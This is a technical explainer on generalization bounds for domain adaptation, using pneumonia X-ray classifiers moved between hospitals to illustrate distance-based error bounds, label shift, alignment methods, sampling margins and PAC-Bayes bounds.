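The bound is more useful for types of film that h often misreads at A. Suppose h is right on 95% of all films at A but only 60% of A's bedside films, and the distance between A's and B's distributions of bedside films and their diagnoses is 0.10. Then h is right on at most 70% of B's bedside films. If half of B's films are bedside films, h's overall accuracy at B is at most 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 85%, where the 1 assumes that h reads every other film correctly.

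A lower bound on the density ratio can also give an upper bound on accuracy. If every kind of labelled film is at least 0.8 times as common at B as at A, and the classifier's error at A is 0.05, then its error at B is at least 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so its accuracy there is at most 96%.

The upper bound gets weaker as the distance grows, so a large distance never proves that h will do badly at B. If the estimated distance is too small, hospital B might reject a classifier that would have worked.

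### When the class proportions differ

A small distance can make errors unavoidable if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than the other. Suppose a network turns each film into features, and h receives only these features. Let p_S and p_T be the shares of films that show pneumonia at A and B, and let q_S and q_T be the shares for which h predicts it.

1. The error at A is at least |p_S − q_S|, because the two shares can differ only through films that h gets wrong.
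2. Whether h predicts pneumonia depends only on the features, so |q_S − q_T| is at most the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, TV_Z.
3. The error at B is at least |p_T − q_T|, for the same reason as at A.

By the triangle inequality, |p_S − p_T| is at most the sum of these three differences, so

err_S(h) + err_T(h) ≥ |p_S − p_T| − TV_Z.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this inequality for two groups of people instead of two hospitals. The inequality also holds for more than two classes if |p_S − p_T| is replaced by the total variation distance between the label distributions.

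If half of hospital A's films and 90% of hospital B's show pneumonia, and the features have the same distribution at both, h's error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 0.4. Its accuracy averaged over the two hospitals is therefore at most 80%. Changing the threshold at which h predicts pneumonia cannot raise this limit. If h flags 70% of films at both hospitals, it is wrong on at least 20% at each. If it flags 50%, it may be perfect at A but is wrong on at least 40% at B.

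Developers train h on A's labels, which keeps its error low at A, so the forced errors occur at B. In principle, h could instead be perfect at B and wrong on 40% of A's films.

In the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. If a network matched the features of the two collections exactly, a classifier with a 5% error at Mount Sinai would be wrong on at least 28% of NIH films.

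The inequality requires no assumption about how the labels depend on the films, but it requires the share of patients at B who have pneumonia. A hospital that knows this share can use step 3 without computing the distance. If discharge records show that 40% of the patients had pneumonia and h flags 25% of their films, h is wrong on at least 15% of the films.

Zhao and Gordon tested the tradeoff on US census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained networks to predict income while hiding gender from the features, and varied how strongly the training emphasized hiding gender. As the emphasis increased, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners fell from 0.189 to 0.028, and the sum of the two error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360. The inequality accounts for only part of this rise in error. Most of the rise came at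 the strongest emphasis, which barely changed the gap.

### The Jensen-Shannon bound

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a similar result with a different distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, D_JS, is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, as in the paper, it lies between 0 and 1. Its square root, d_JS, satisfies the triangle inequality. If d_JS is at least as large between the label distributions as between the feature distributions, then

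err_S(h) + err_T(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))².

For pneumonia shares of 0.5 and 0.9, the midpoint is 0.7 and D_JS is 0.147. With matched features, the errors therefore add up to at least 0.073. Zhao and Gordon also give a version that uses the Hellinger distance. The table compares all three on these numbers.

| Distance | Errors add up to at least | Average accuracy at most |
|---|---|---|
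| Total variation | 0.400 | 80.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.073 | 96.3% |
| Hellinger | 0.053 | 97.4% |

The total variation version is always the strongest with matched features. The Jensen-Shannon proof loses precision partly because it works with the square roots of the errors and then squares their sum. An intermediate step gives √err_S + √err_T ≥ 0.383, so a classifier with no errors at A has an error of at least 0.147 at B, twice what the final theorem guarantees.

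The Jensen-Shannon version can still be better when the features differ. Suppose pneumonia appears in none of A's films and 10% of B's, and the only feature is "present" in 45% of A's films and 55% of B's. The total variation distance is 0.10 for both the labels and the feature, so the elementary bound is zero, while the Jensen-Shannon bound is about 0.01.

*Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that the theorem's condition is hard to test in practice because doing so requires the target's class proportions as well as the divergence between the features.

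### Perfect alignment and complete failure

Even with equal class proportions, as described earlier, matched features can leave h always right at A and always wrong at B. Zhao and colleagues show this with an example on a line:

- The source is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5.
- The target is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5.

Suppose the source points are uniform between −1 and 0, the target points are uniform between 1 and 2, and a classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere is perfect on both. If a network then adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point, both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, and every distance between them is zero. But the source points labeled 1 are now in the upper half of that interval, and the target points labeled 1 are in the lower half. Any prediction at a given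 point is therefore right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so the two error rates of any classifier applied after the shift add up to 1.

Half of the labels in each distribution are 1, so all three lower bounds on the summed error are zero here. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this for their own bound. The classical bound still holds because the joint error λ rises from 0 to 1 when the network moves the points.

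A different map would have aligned the labels as well as the distributions. If the network replaces each target point x by 2 − x and still adds 1 to each source point, the distributions again match exactly, and the label is 1 in the upper half of both. The two maps have the same source error and the same distance, so a training method that minimises only these two quantities may end up with either.

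### What happens when training shrinks the distance

Methods such as DANN minimise these two quantities. Wilson and Cook (2018), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, report that most recent methods at the time aligned the two domains by learning features that look alike in both. Such training reduces the first two terms of the classical bound but can raise the third, λ, as in the example on a line. The bound therefore supports these methods less than it seems to.

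If two hospitals have different class proportions, matching their feature distributions exactly means that the relation between features and labels must differ between them. The overall share of pneumonia is the average, over the features, of the probability of pneumonia given the features. If the feature distributions are the same but the shares differ, those probabilities must differ. Covariate shift therefore cannot hold in the matched features, even if it held for the films. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) makes the same point.

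Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on three collections of digit images with different class proportions. In all four adaptation tasks they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly for about ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) tested the proportions used above in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*. Their synthetic data had one Gaussian cloud per class, with the classes equally common in the source and split 10%/90% in the target. A network trained on the source alone reached 89.4% accuracy on the target. DANN lowered this to 59.1%, close to the 60% limit for a classifier with matched features and no source errors. When the classes were equally common in the target too, DANN exceeded 99%.

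### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues argue for relaxing alignment rather than abandoning it. They don't require equal feature distributions, only that no feature value be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. By the earlier density-ratio bound, the target error is then at most (1 + β) times the source error, provided that labels depend on features in the same way in both distributions. The condition is asymmetric, so the source may contain kinds of examples that the target lacks.

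The relaxed condition allows the class proportions to differ. If the features separate the classes perfectly and the share of pneumonia rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the features of pneumonia films become 1.8 times as common. A β of 0.8 therefore permits a perfect classifier. The total variation distance between the training and test distributions of these features is 0.4, which makes the lower bound on the summed error zero.

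A smaller β forces errors again. With β = 0.5 and no source errors, h can flag at most 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of target examples, so it misses at least 15% of them. Increasing β weakens the guarantee because it multiplies the source error by a larger factor.

To train with this condition, Wu and colleagues replace DANN's distance with distances that are zero whenever the condition holds. One version matches only the fraction 1/(1 + β) of each source batch that looks most like the target. On the synthetic data, all five versions reached at least 99.5% accuracy with β = 4. With β = 0.5, two versions reached 97.6% and 99.9%, above the 85% limit derived earlier. In those runs, training therefore cannot have both enforced the condition and kept the source error near zero.

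The next table shows target accuracy on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The source always contains all ten digits in equal numbers. The last column gives the accuracy of the version that matches part of each source batch.

| Source and target | Target digits | No adaptation | DANN | Relaxed, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
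| MNIST to USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS to MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

When half of the digits are missing from the target, the distance between the label distributions is 0.5. Exact matching with no source errors would then limit target accuracy to 50%. DANN did worse than no adaptation in three of the four cases with missing digits. The relaxed version did better than no adaptation in all four, but this depended on β. With β = 1, which is just large enough in theory, its accuracy on digits 5–9 from MNIST to USPS was 49.1%, about ten points below no adaptation. A hospital without target labels could not tell which β works best.

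Relaxed alignment also allows the failure in the example of Zhao and colleagues, because the features there match exactly and so satisfy the condition for every β. Wu and colleagues therefore add the assumption that almost every target input is connected to an input that also occurs at the source, through small steps between target inputs with the same label. If the network keeps the two source classes well apart and does not stretch distances too much, no small step can lead from one class's features to the other's, so every input in the chain is classified correctly.

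Their theorem limits the target error to

(1 + β) err_S(h) + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃.

Here δ₁ is the share of target examples whose features violate the density limit, δ₂ is the share of source examples outside two well-separated groups, and δ₃ is the share of target inputs without a suitable chain. If β is 0.8, the source error is 0.02 and each δ is 0.01, the limit is 0.112. Hospital B cannot measure δ₃, because the chains depend on the target labels. Wu and colleagues illustrate the assumption with cats and dogs that are small or medium at the source and medium or large at the target. They note that the assumption may not cover domains that share no inputs.

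*Adversarial Support Alignment* (Tong, Garipov and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the condition further, requiring only that the same feature values can occur in both domains, however common each value is. In the paper's tests, this method was more robust to changes in class proportions than other alignment methods. But it can still align one class's features with another's, so *CASUAL* (2023) proposes aligning each class separately.

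### Correcting the proportions before matching

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) keeps exact matching but first reweights the source so that its class proportions equal the target's. If the share of pneumonia films is 0.5 at A and 0.9 at the target, each pneumonia film at A gets a weight of 1.8 and each healthy film a weight of 0.2.

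This requires an estimate of the class proportions at B. If the features within each class have the same distribution at both hospitals, h's predictions provide one. Suppose h flags 85% of pneumonia films and 2.5% of healthy films at A, and 35.5% of all films at B. The share p of pneumonia at B then satisfies 0.85p + 0.025(1 − p) = 0.355, so p = 0.40. But if training has matched the unweighted features, h flags the same share of films at both hospitals, and the calculation returns A's proportions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues update the weights throughout training and acknowledge that the weights are not guaranteed to converge to the true values.

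On 100 digit tasks with varying proportions, the reweighted version of DANN beat the original every time, by 6.55 percentage points on average. With the true weights, the average gain was 8.14 points. These figures use the best test accuracy reached during training, which a hospital without target labels could not identify.

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) got less favourable results in a larger comparison, *RLSbench*, which tested 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target datasets. Popular methods often improved on source-only training when the class proportions stayed the same, but did worse than it when the proportions changed severely. Methods designed for changing proportions, including a reweighted version of CDAN from Tachet des Combes and colleagues, also often failed to beat source-only training.

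A simpler correction worked better. Garg and colleagues resample the source so that all classes are equally common, and the target so that all predicted classes are equally common. If the predictions are good enough, this removes most of the difference in class proportions before any matching. After training, they multiply the classifier's class probabilities by the estimated target proportions and rescale them to add up to 1. Under large changes in proportions, the correction often raised the accuracy of existing methods by 2 to 10 percentage points. When the proportions did not change, it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

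## When does the bound become vacuous?

With a source error of 0.05, the total variation bound on the error at hospital B is 0.5 when the distance is 0.45. When the distance reaches 0.95, the bound reaches 1 and is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. A large shift is the simplest reason for a vacuous bound, but small shifts in many dimensions, small samples or a badly chosen kernel can also cause one.

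### Large shifts

For a source error e, the total variation bound reaches 1 when the distance is 1 − e, and the Hellinger bound reaches 1 when the squared distance is 1 − √e.

| Source error | Total variation at which the limit is 0.5 | Total variation at which it is 1 | Squared Hellinger at which the limit is 0.5 | Squared Hellinger at which it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.226 | 0.900 |
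| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.051 | 0.553 |

The same target distribution attains both thresholds for a limit of 1. It consists of A's labelled films without those that h classifies correctly. With e = 0.05, each remaining film becomes 20 times as common, and h misclassifies all of them. The probability of a mistake rises from 0.05 to 1, so the total variation distance is 0.95. The inner product of the square roots of the two densities is the integral of s/√e over the mistakes, which equals √e = 0.224, so the squared Hellinger distance is 0.776. In the earlier example where h misclassifies exactly the films with a chest tube, this target is a hospital that X-rays only patients with chest tubes.

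No distribution closer to A, by either distance, can make h wrong every time. Beyond the threshold, the distance alone cannot rule that out.

As noted earlier, both distances equal 1 when A and B have no films in common. A single dead pixel in B's scanner is enough to cause this, if that pixel varies continuously at A. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) point out in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians* that two Gaussians are likewise at a total variation distance of 1 whenever they lie in different flat subspaces.

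The distance at which the MMD and Wasserstein bounds become vacuous depends on the loss, because the bounds multiply the distance by the loss's norm B (for MMD) or slope L (for Wasserstein). Without a remainder, the MMD bound reaches 1 at a distance of (1 − e)/B. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD never exceeds √2, so for e = 0.05 the bound stays below 1 when B is below 0.67.

### Many dimensions

Suppose a film consists of d independent measurements, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Every mean is 0 at hospital A and 0.1 at hospital B. Devroye and colleagues quote an exact formula for two Gaussians with the same covariance. The total variation distance between them is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −δ/2 and δ/2, where δ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. In this example the squared shifts sum to 0.01d, so δ = 0.1√d.

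| Measurements | δ | Total variation | Hellinger | Limit on an error of 0.05, total variation | Limit, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Vacuous | Vacuous |

The total variation limit passes 0.5 at 143 measurements and 1 at 1,537. An X-ray of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million measurements. If they varied independently, a shift of 0.004 standard deviations in each would make the bound vacuous.

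Suppose h reads only one of the measurements, and the probability of each label given that measurement is the same at both hospitals. Then the accuracy of h can fall by at most 0.04, however many other measurements the film contains. The bound for all 2,500 measurements is still correct for other classifiers, such as one that is wrong whenever the average of all the measurements exceeds 0.033. At A, this average has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the error is 5%. At B, the average is centred on 0.1, five standard deviations higher, and the error is 99.96%.

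Real pixels are correlated, which can make the distance smaller or larger. If two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.99 and both become brighter by 0.1, the total variation distance is 0.04. If one becomes brighter and the other darker by the same amount, the distance is 0.52, because neighbouring pixels at A rarely differ that much.

Changes in the amount of noise accumulate the same way. If B's scanner raises the variance of each of 2,500 independent measurements by 10% without changing the means, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.76, and the total variation distance is at least as large.

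### Measuring the distance on features or outputs

One remedy is to compare the distributions of only the features that the classifier uses. This never increases the total variation distance, as Devroye and colleagues show with a pairing argument. If we pair A's films with B's so that as many pairs as possible are identical, the share of pairs that differ is the total variation distance. Identical films have identical features, so the share of pairs whose features differ cannot be larger. In the example, keeping only the measurement that h uses reduces the distance from 0.99 to 0.04.

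However, covariate shift must now hold for the features. As explained earlier, it can fail for them even if it holds for the films.

The extreme case compares only the classifier's answers. For two classes, the total variation distance between the answers is the change in the share of films that h flags, which hospital B can estimate from a few hundred unlabelled films. But the bound then assumes that the probability of pneumonia given h's answer is the same at both hospitals.

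Suppose that at A, 20% of films show pneumonia, and h flags 85% of these and 2.5% of the healthy films. It therefore flags 19% of all films and has an accuracy of 95%. At B, 40% of films show pneumonia, but h flags only 43.75% of these because the scanner is blurrier. It still flags 2.5% of the healthy films, and so 19% of all films. The distance between the distributions of h's answers at A and B is therefore zero, even though its accuracy at B is only 76%.

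Distances in feature space can also hide a second assumption. In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) study how the error on the original data changes when developers replace a model with one trained on shifted data. They measure the Wasserstein distance between features because they consider distances between raw pixels unstable and semantically meaningless. To relate this to the distance between inputs, they assume that the feature map neither stretches nor shrinks distances by more than fixed factors. A network that gives two different films the same features violates this assumption. In practice, they replace the unknown factor with a setting that defaults to 1.

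Anjidani and colleagues also need a limit on the slope of the loss, which they estimate by a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the slopes at held-out examples. As they state, their final inequality holds only if this estimate is at least as large as the true maximum slope. This condition can easily fail. For example, if the loss is flat at every sampled film but jumps somewhere between them, the estimate is zero. They use the result mainly as a diagnostic and to rank risky updates, and a valid upper limit matters less for those uses.

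### Too few samples

Hospitals have samples, not distributions, so a bound needs a margin for sampling error. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, prove such a margin for the MMD. Let the kernel take values between 0 and K, and let each hospital supply m films. Breitholtz and Johansson use the theorem with half of the permitted failure probability δ, keeping the other half for the source error, and add

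2√(K/m) × (2 + √log(4/δ)).

The next table gives this margin for K = 1 and δ = 0.05, next to comparable figures for the Wasserstein distance. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit bounds on the average distance between a sample and its own distribution, and the table doubles them because there are two samples. Inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any coordinate, so the true Wasserstein distance never exceeds 1.

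| Films from each hospital | MMD, any dimension | Wasserstein, 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 3.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 3.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 3.53 |

Using a hundred times as many films divides the MMD margin by ten but, in 100 dimensions, reduces the Wasserstein margin by less than 5%. Weed and Bach (2017) explain in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* that for distributions with a density in more than two dimensions, the error shrinks exactly like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions, so halving the error in 100 dimensions takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many examples.

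Better constants would not solve this. Fournier also gives a lower limit on the distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from. For inputs spread evenly over a ball of diameter 1 in 100 dimensions, that distance is at least about 0.44 with a sample of 100,000.

Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much lower than the number of pixels. If all films lay on a smooth five-dimensional surface, the error would shrink like n^(−1/5). The rate can also be much faster for small samples than for large ones, for instance if the films form a few tight clusters. But a hospital that relies on this result must justify its figure for the intrinsic dimension.

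Anjidani and colleagues treat the sampling error of the Wasserstein distance as a remainder that shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. With 100 features, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, their formula gives each remainder as 0.90 times a constant that depends on the unknown distribution.

### A smaller margin for an upper limit

Gretton and colleagues' theorem limits the error of the estimate in both directions, but hospital B only needs to know that the true MMD is not much larger than the estimate. The usual estimate is the length of the difference between two sample averages. The average length of a random vector is at least the length of its average, so the estimate is too high on average. Only its random fluctuation can make it too low. The same inequality that controls fluctuations in Gretton and colleagues' proof then gives a margin of

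2√(K log(2/δ)/m),

again using half of δ. This is 0.12 for 1,000 films from each hospital, 0.038 for 10,000 and 0.012 for 100,000, less than half of the margins in the table.

The same argument works for the Wasserstein distance, since its sample estimate is also too high on average. But in high dimensions the overestimate can be large. Two samples of 100,000 points drawn uniformly from the same 100-dimensional ball would, on average, appear to be at least 0.44 apart. The bound would be valid but would reflect a large shift where there is none.

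For total variation distance, no margin works for all distributions. In an example from Gretton and colleagues, hospital B's distribution is a random choice among a million films drawn at random from hospital A. If A's films vary continuously, the total variation distance is 1. Yet a sample of 1,000 films from B has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats (the paper gives 63%), and a sample without repeats is indistinguishable from 1,000 fresh films from A. A test that finds no significant difference between the hospitals therefore does not put an upper limit on the total variation distance. The MMD here is only about 0.001, so the example does not undermine the MMD margin.

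Even when the Hellinger distance is known, the source error is estimated from a sample, so the bound becomes vacuous at a smaller distance than it would if the error were known exactly. In the version by Weber and colleagues, estimating a source error of 0.05 from 1,000 labelled examples lowers the largest usable squared distance from 0.776 to about 0.67 at 99% confidence.

### Choosing the bandwidth

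In the earlier example of two normal curves, where the true increase in error is 0.197, a narrower kernel always gave a tighter bound because the remainder shrank by more than B × MMD grew. But those figures were computed from exact distances. When the distance is estimated from samples, the norm B also multiplies the sampling margin, and a narrow kernel needs a large B.

The table adds B times the smaller sampling margin to the limits calculated earlier, assuming that the estimated MMD equals the true one.

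| Bandwidth | Norm B | Limit with exact MMD | 1,000 films each | 10,000 films each | 100,000 films each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2.82 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 8.93 | 0.27 | 1.35 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The narrowest kernel gives the tightest limit with exact distances but the loosest with 1,000 films. Of these five bandwidths, 0.5 gives the tightest limit for 1,000 films, and 0.1 does for the larger samples.

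A common rule sets the bandwidth to the median distance between the pooled examples. In *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*, an earlier paper on testing whether two distributions differ, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues call this rule a heuristic, a compromise between very narrow and very wide kernels, both of which make the MMD useless for telling samples apart. The rule doesn't take the loss into account. In the example with 100,000 films, it gives a bandwidth of about 1 and a limit of 0.59, while a bandwidth of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.34.

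The rule does worse in high dimensions, where a large norm B can offset a small MMD. With 2,500 independent measurements, the median distance is about 71, and a shift of 0.1 in each measurement gives an MMD of only 0.055, compared with a total variation distance of 0.99. However, a function of norm B has no slope steeper than B divided by the bandwidth. If the probability of a mistake rises by 0.1 for each unit of a single measurement, B must be at least 7.1 to represent it without a remainder. B × MMD is then at least 0.39, while the actual change in error is about 0.01. A kernel that compares only the relevant measurement avoids this problem but requires the assumptions described above.

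Breitholtz and Johansson compute the MMD for several kernel bandwidths and use the largest value. This value is large enough for the bound to hold if the loss has a norm of at most 1 for any one of those kernels, even if nobody knows which one. It is not guaranteed to be large enough if the norm exceeds 1 for all of them. They also state that they did not adjust their MMD values for sampling error.

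### Choosing a kernel on the same data

The sampling margins above assume that the kernel was chosen without looking at the samples. Someone who tries many kernels and reports the one with the lowest bound may have picked a kernel whose estimate is too low by chance.

The correction is small if the candidate kernels form a short list fixed in advance. Ariq and colleagues use a margin that holds for all J kernels on such a list at once. With 10,000 films from each hospital, kernel values up to 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the margin is 0.074 for one kernel, 0.089 for ten and 0.101 for a hundred.

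The error limit is much larger when a neural network learns the kernel from the samples. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves a limit on the error of the estimated squared MMD that holds for every setting of D parameters at once. This limit grows roughly like √(D log n / n) for n examples. With 10,000 examples, kernel values up to 1 and 1,000 parameters confined to a ball of radius 1, it is at least 8.8, although the squared MMD cannot exceed 4. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) gives a related result for bounded kernels of limited slope when the samples also determine which function transforms the data before the comparison.

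Splitting the data avoids both problems. The developers choose the kernel and the features using one part of the films and compute the MMD on the rest, so the margin for a single fixed kernel applies.

### How to check a reported bound

Suppose the developers of h report that its error at hospital B is at most 0.15. They have added an MMD of 0.10, estimated from 1,000 films at each hospital, to an error of 0.05 on 1,000 labelled films from A. Discharge records show that 20% of B's patients have pneumonia. A reader can check the claim in this order:

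1. Compare the limit with the error of the best constant answer. Calling every film healthy would be wrong 20% of the time at B, so a useful limit must be below 0.20. The reported 0.15 passes.
2. Find out what the distance compares. If it leaves out the labels, look for the assumption that replaces them. Here the MMD compares films, so the claim needs covariate shift.
3. Look for the factor in front of the distance. Adding the MMD directly assumes that the loss has a norm of at most 1 and no remainder. Suppose the developers can justify a norm of 0.9 and a total remainder of 0.02. The limit becomes 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.16. For a Wasserstein bound, look for the slope, and for proof that it covers all inputs.
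4. Check that the distance is an upper limit. The accuracy of a source-versus-target classifier gives only a lower limit on total variation distance, so it cannot support this kind of claim. An MMD estimate needs a sampling margin, here 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.11. The source error needs one too, which is 0.043 for 1,000 labelled films. The limit is now 0.31, well above 0.20.
5. Ask how the developers chose the kernel and the features. If they used the same films to choose among ten kernels, the margin must cover all ten. If they trained a network on those films, they should compute the MMD again on new ones.
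6. Set the estimated distance to zero and recalculate. The limit is still 0.22, so with these samples the developers could not have given a useful guarantee even if the two sets of films had looked identical. With 100,000 films from each hospital, all of A's labelled, and the same estimates, the limit would be 0.18, which is below 0.20. If the limit stayed too high with unlimited data, the developers would need a different distance, a smaller remainder or labels from B.

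## How tight are the bounds on real data?

Judging how tight a bound is requires computing it for a real classifier and comparing it with the classifier's true error on the target distribution. Researchers have rarely done this. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 published bounds and found that no paper had computed its whole bound. Some had computed parts, generally for classifiers simpler than neural networks. Most papers use their bound to motivate a training method, which does not require knowing the bound's value.

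Hospital B could not compute most of these bounds, because 22 of the 25 contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, usually a version of the joint error λ. If the training and test distributions overlap, one could in principle estimate λ by importance weighting, but doing so requires finding a classifier that does well on both, which is the problem the developers started with. In September 2026, Chen and Xia still described the joint error as "widely recognized as loose and non-estimable".

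Only three bounds are free of such terms under covariate shift and overlap. Two of them depend on a measure of how rich the class of networks is. This measure is intractable for neural networks, and the VC dimension, which can replace it, is usually so large that the bound is uninformative. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore replaced that part of both bounds with a PAC-Bayes analysis, which the third bound already used.

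### Two tasks with a known shift

They tested the bounds on two image tasks they built so that covariate shift and overlap would hold and the density ratios would be known. If a bound fails under these conditions, it is unlikely to work at hospital B.

In the first task, the classifier has to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. The images come from MNIST, which has plain backgrounds, and MNIST-M, which blends the same digits with patches of photographs. The source contains 11/12 of the MNIST zeros and 1/12 of the MNIST-M zeros. With each successive digit, the MNIST-M share rises by 1/12, reaching 10/12 for the nines, and the MNIST share falls by the same amount. The target contains the remaining images. MNIST-M zeros are therefore 11 times as common in the target as in the source, the highest ratio for any kind of image.

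The source data for the X-ray task combines the CheXpert collection with 20% of the ChestX-ray14 collection, for a total of 246,072 X-rays. The target is the remaining 89,696 X-rays from ChestX-ray14. ChestX-ray14 makes up about 9% of the source and all of the target, so the largest density ratio is again about 11. The classifier predicts whether an X-ray is labelled "no finding". For most experiments, Breitholtz and Johansson shrank the X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels.

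These proportions also determine the total variation distances, which the paper does not report. Although the largest density ratio is the same in both cases, the distance is about 0.42 for the digits, if all ten are equally common, and 0.91 for the X-rays. A digit classifier with a source error of 0.02 therefore has a target error of at most 0.44, before any allowance for sampling error. For the X-rays, the limit would be 0.91 even with a source error of zero.

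Covariate shift is certain in the digit task, because the digit determines the label. In the X-ray task, the two collections can label similar films differently, partly because Breitholtz and Johansson counted uncertain CheXpert labels as positive. If a film could have come from either collection, the probability of its label would then differ between source and target. Covariate shift therefore requires that each film's collection be identifiable from the film itself. Zech and colleagues' network recognised hospital systems almost without error, which suggests that this requirement is a minor worry, at least for films at full resolution.

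### PAC-Bayes bounds

A network's error on its training data is usually lower than its error on new data. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds correct for this. They apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution, not to one fixed network. One chooses a prior distribution over the weights, π, before seeing the data, and a posterior distribution, ρ, after training. The posterior is typically a normal distribution centred on the trained weights.

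Breitholtz and Johansson start from a bound by McAllester. With m labelled examples and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

average error ≤ (1/γ) × average training error + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m),

where both averages are over networks drawn from ρ. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With γ = ½, the limit is twice the training error plus 2(KL + log(1/δ))/m.

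If the prior and the posterior are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Suppose σ is 0.03 and training moves each of a million weights by 0.006. The distance is 6 and the divergence is 20,000. With 40,000 examples, a training error of 0.02 and γ = ½, the limit is 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04, which is vacuous. A larger σ would reduce the divergence, but the extra noise in the weights would make the network less accurate.

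The remedy is to let part of the training data set the prior:

1. Set aside a share α of the labelled source examples, such as 30%.
2. Train the network on that share for one pass through the data, and centre the prior on the resulting weights.
3. Continue training from there on all the labelled source examples for five passes, and centre the posterior on the result.
4. Compute the bound on the examples outside the share α, which had no influence on the prior.

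The weights now move only from the prior's centre to the posterior's. If that distance is 0.42, the divergence is about 98, and with 40,000 examples left for step 4, the limit falls from 1.04 to 0.045.

If the network did not change after step 2, the examples in step 4 would be an ordinary held-out test set. The developers at hospital A already have such a set, so they can bound the source error of h with a simple sampling margin and do not need PAC-Bayes. The method is for developers who want to train on all their labelled data and still get a guarantee.

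### Four ways to reach the target

McAllester's bound covers only the source. Two of the four bounds extend it to the target by splitting the error into parts. For two networks drawn independently from the posterior, let d be the probability that they disagree on an example, and e the probability that both are wrong. With two classes, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so the average error is d/2 + e. Hospital B can measure d on its unlabelled films, which leaves only e to bound.

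| Bound | Limit on target error, before sampling terms | What one must know |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Source error, plus half the change in d, plus the change in e | Target labels, for the change in e |
| Multiplicative | Half of d on the target, plus the largest density ratio times e on the source | The largest density ratio |
| Importance weighting | Source error with each example weighted by its density ratio | Every density ratio |
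| MMD | Source error plus the MMD | That the loss has a norm of at most 1 |

Germain and colleagues derived the additive and multiplicative bounds. Breitholtz and Johansson derived the other two, one by combining McAllester's bound with importance weighting and the other by combining it with the MMD.

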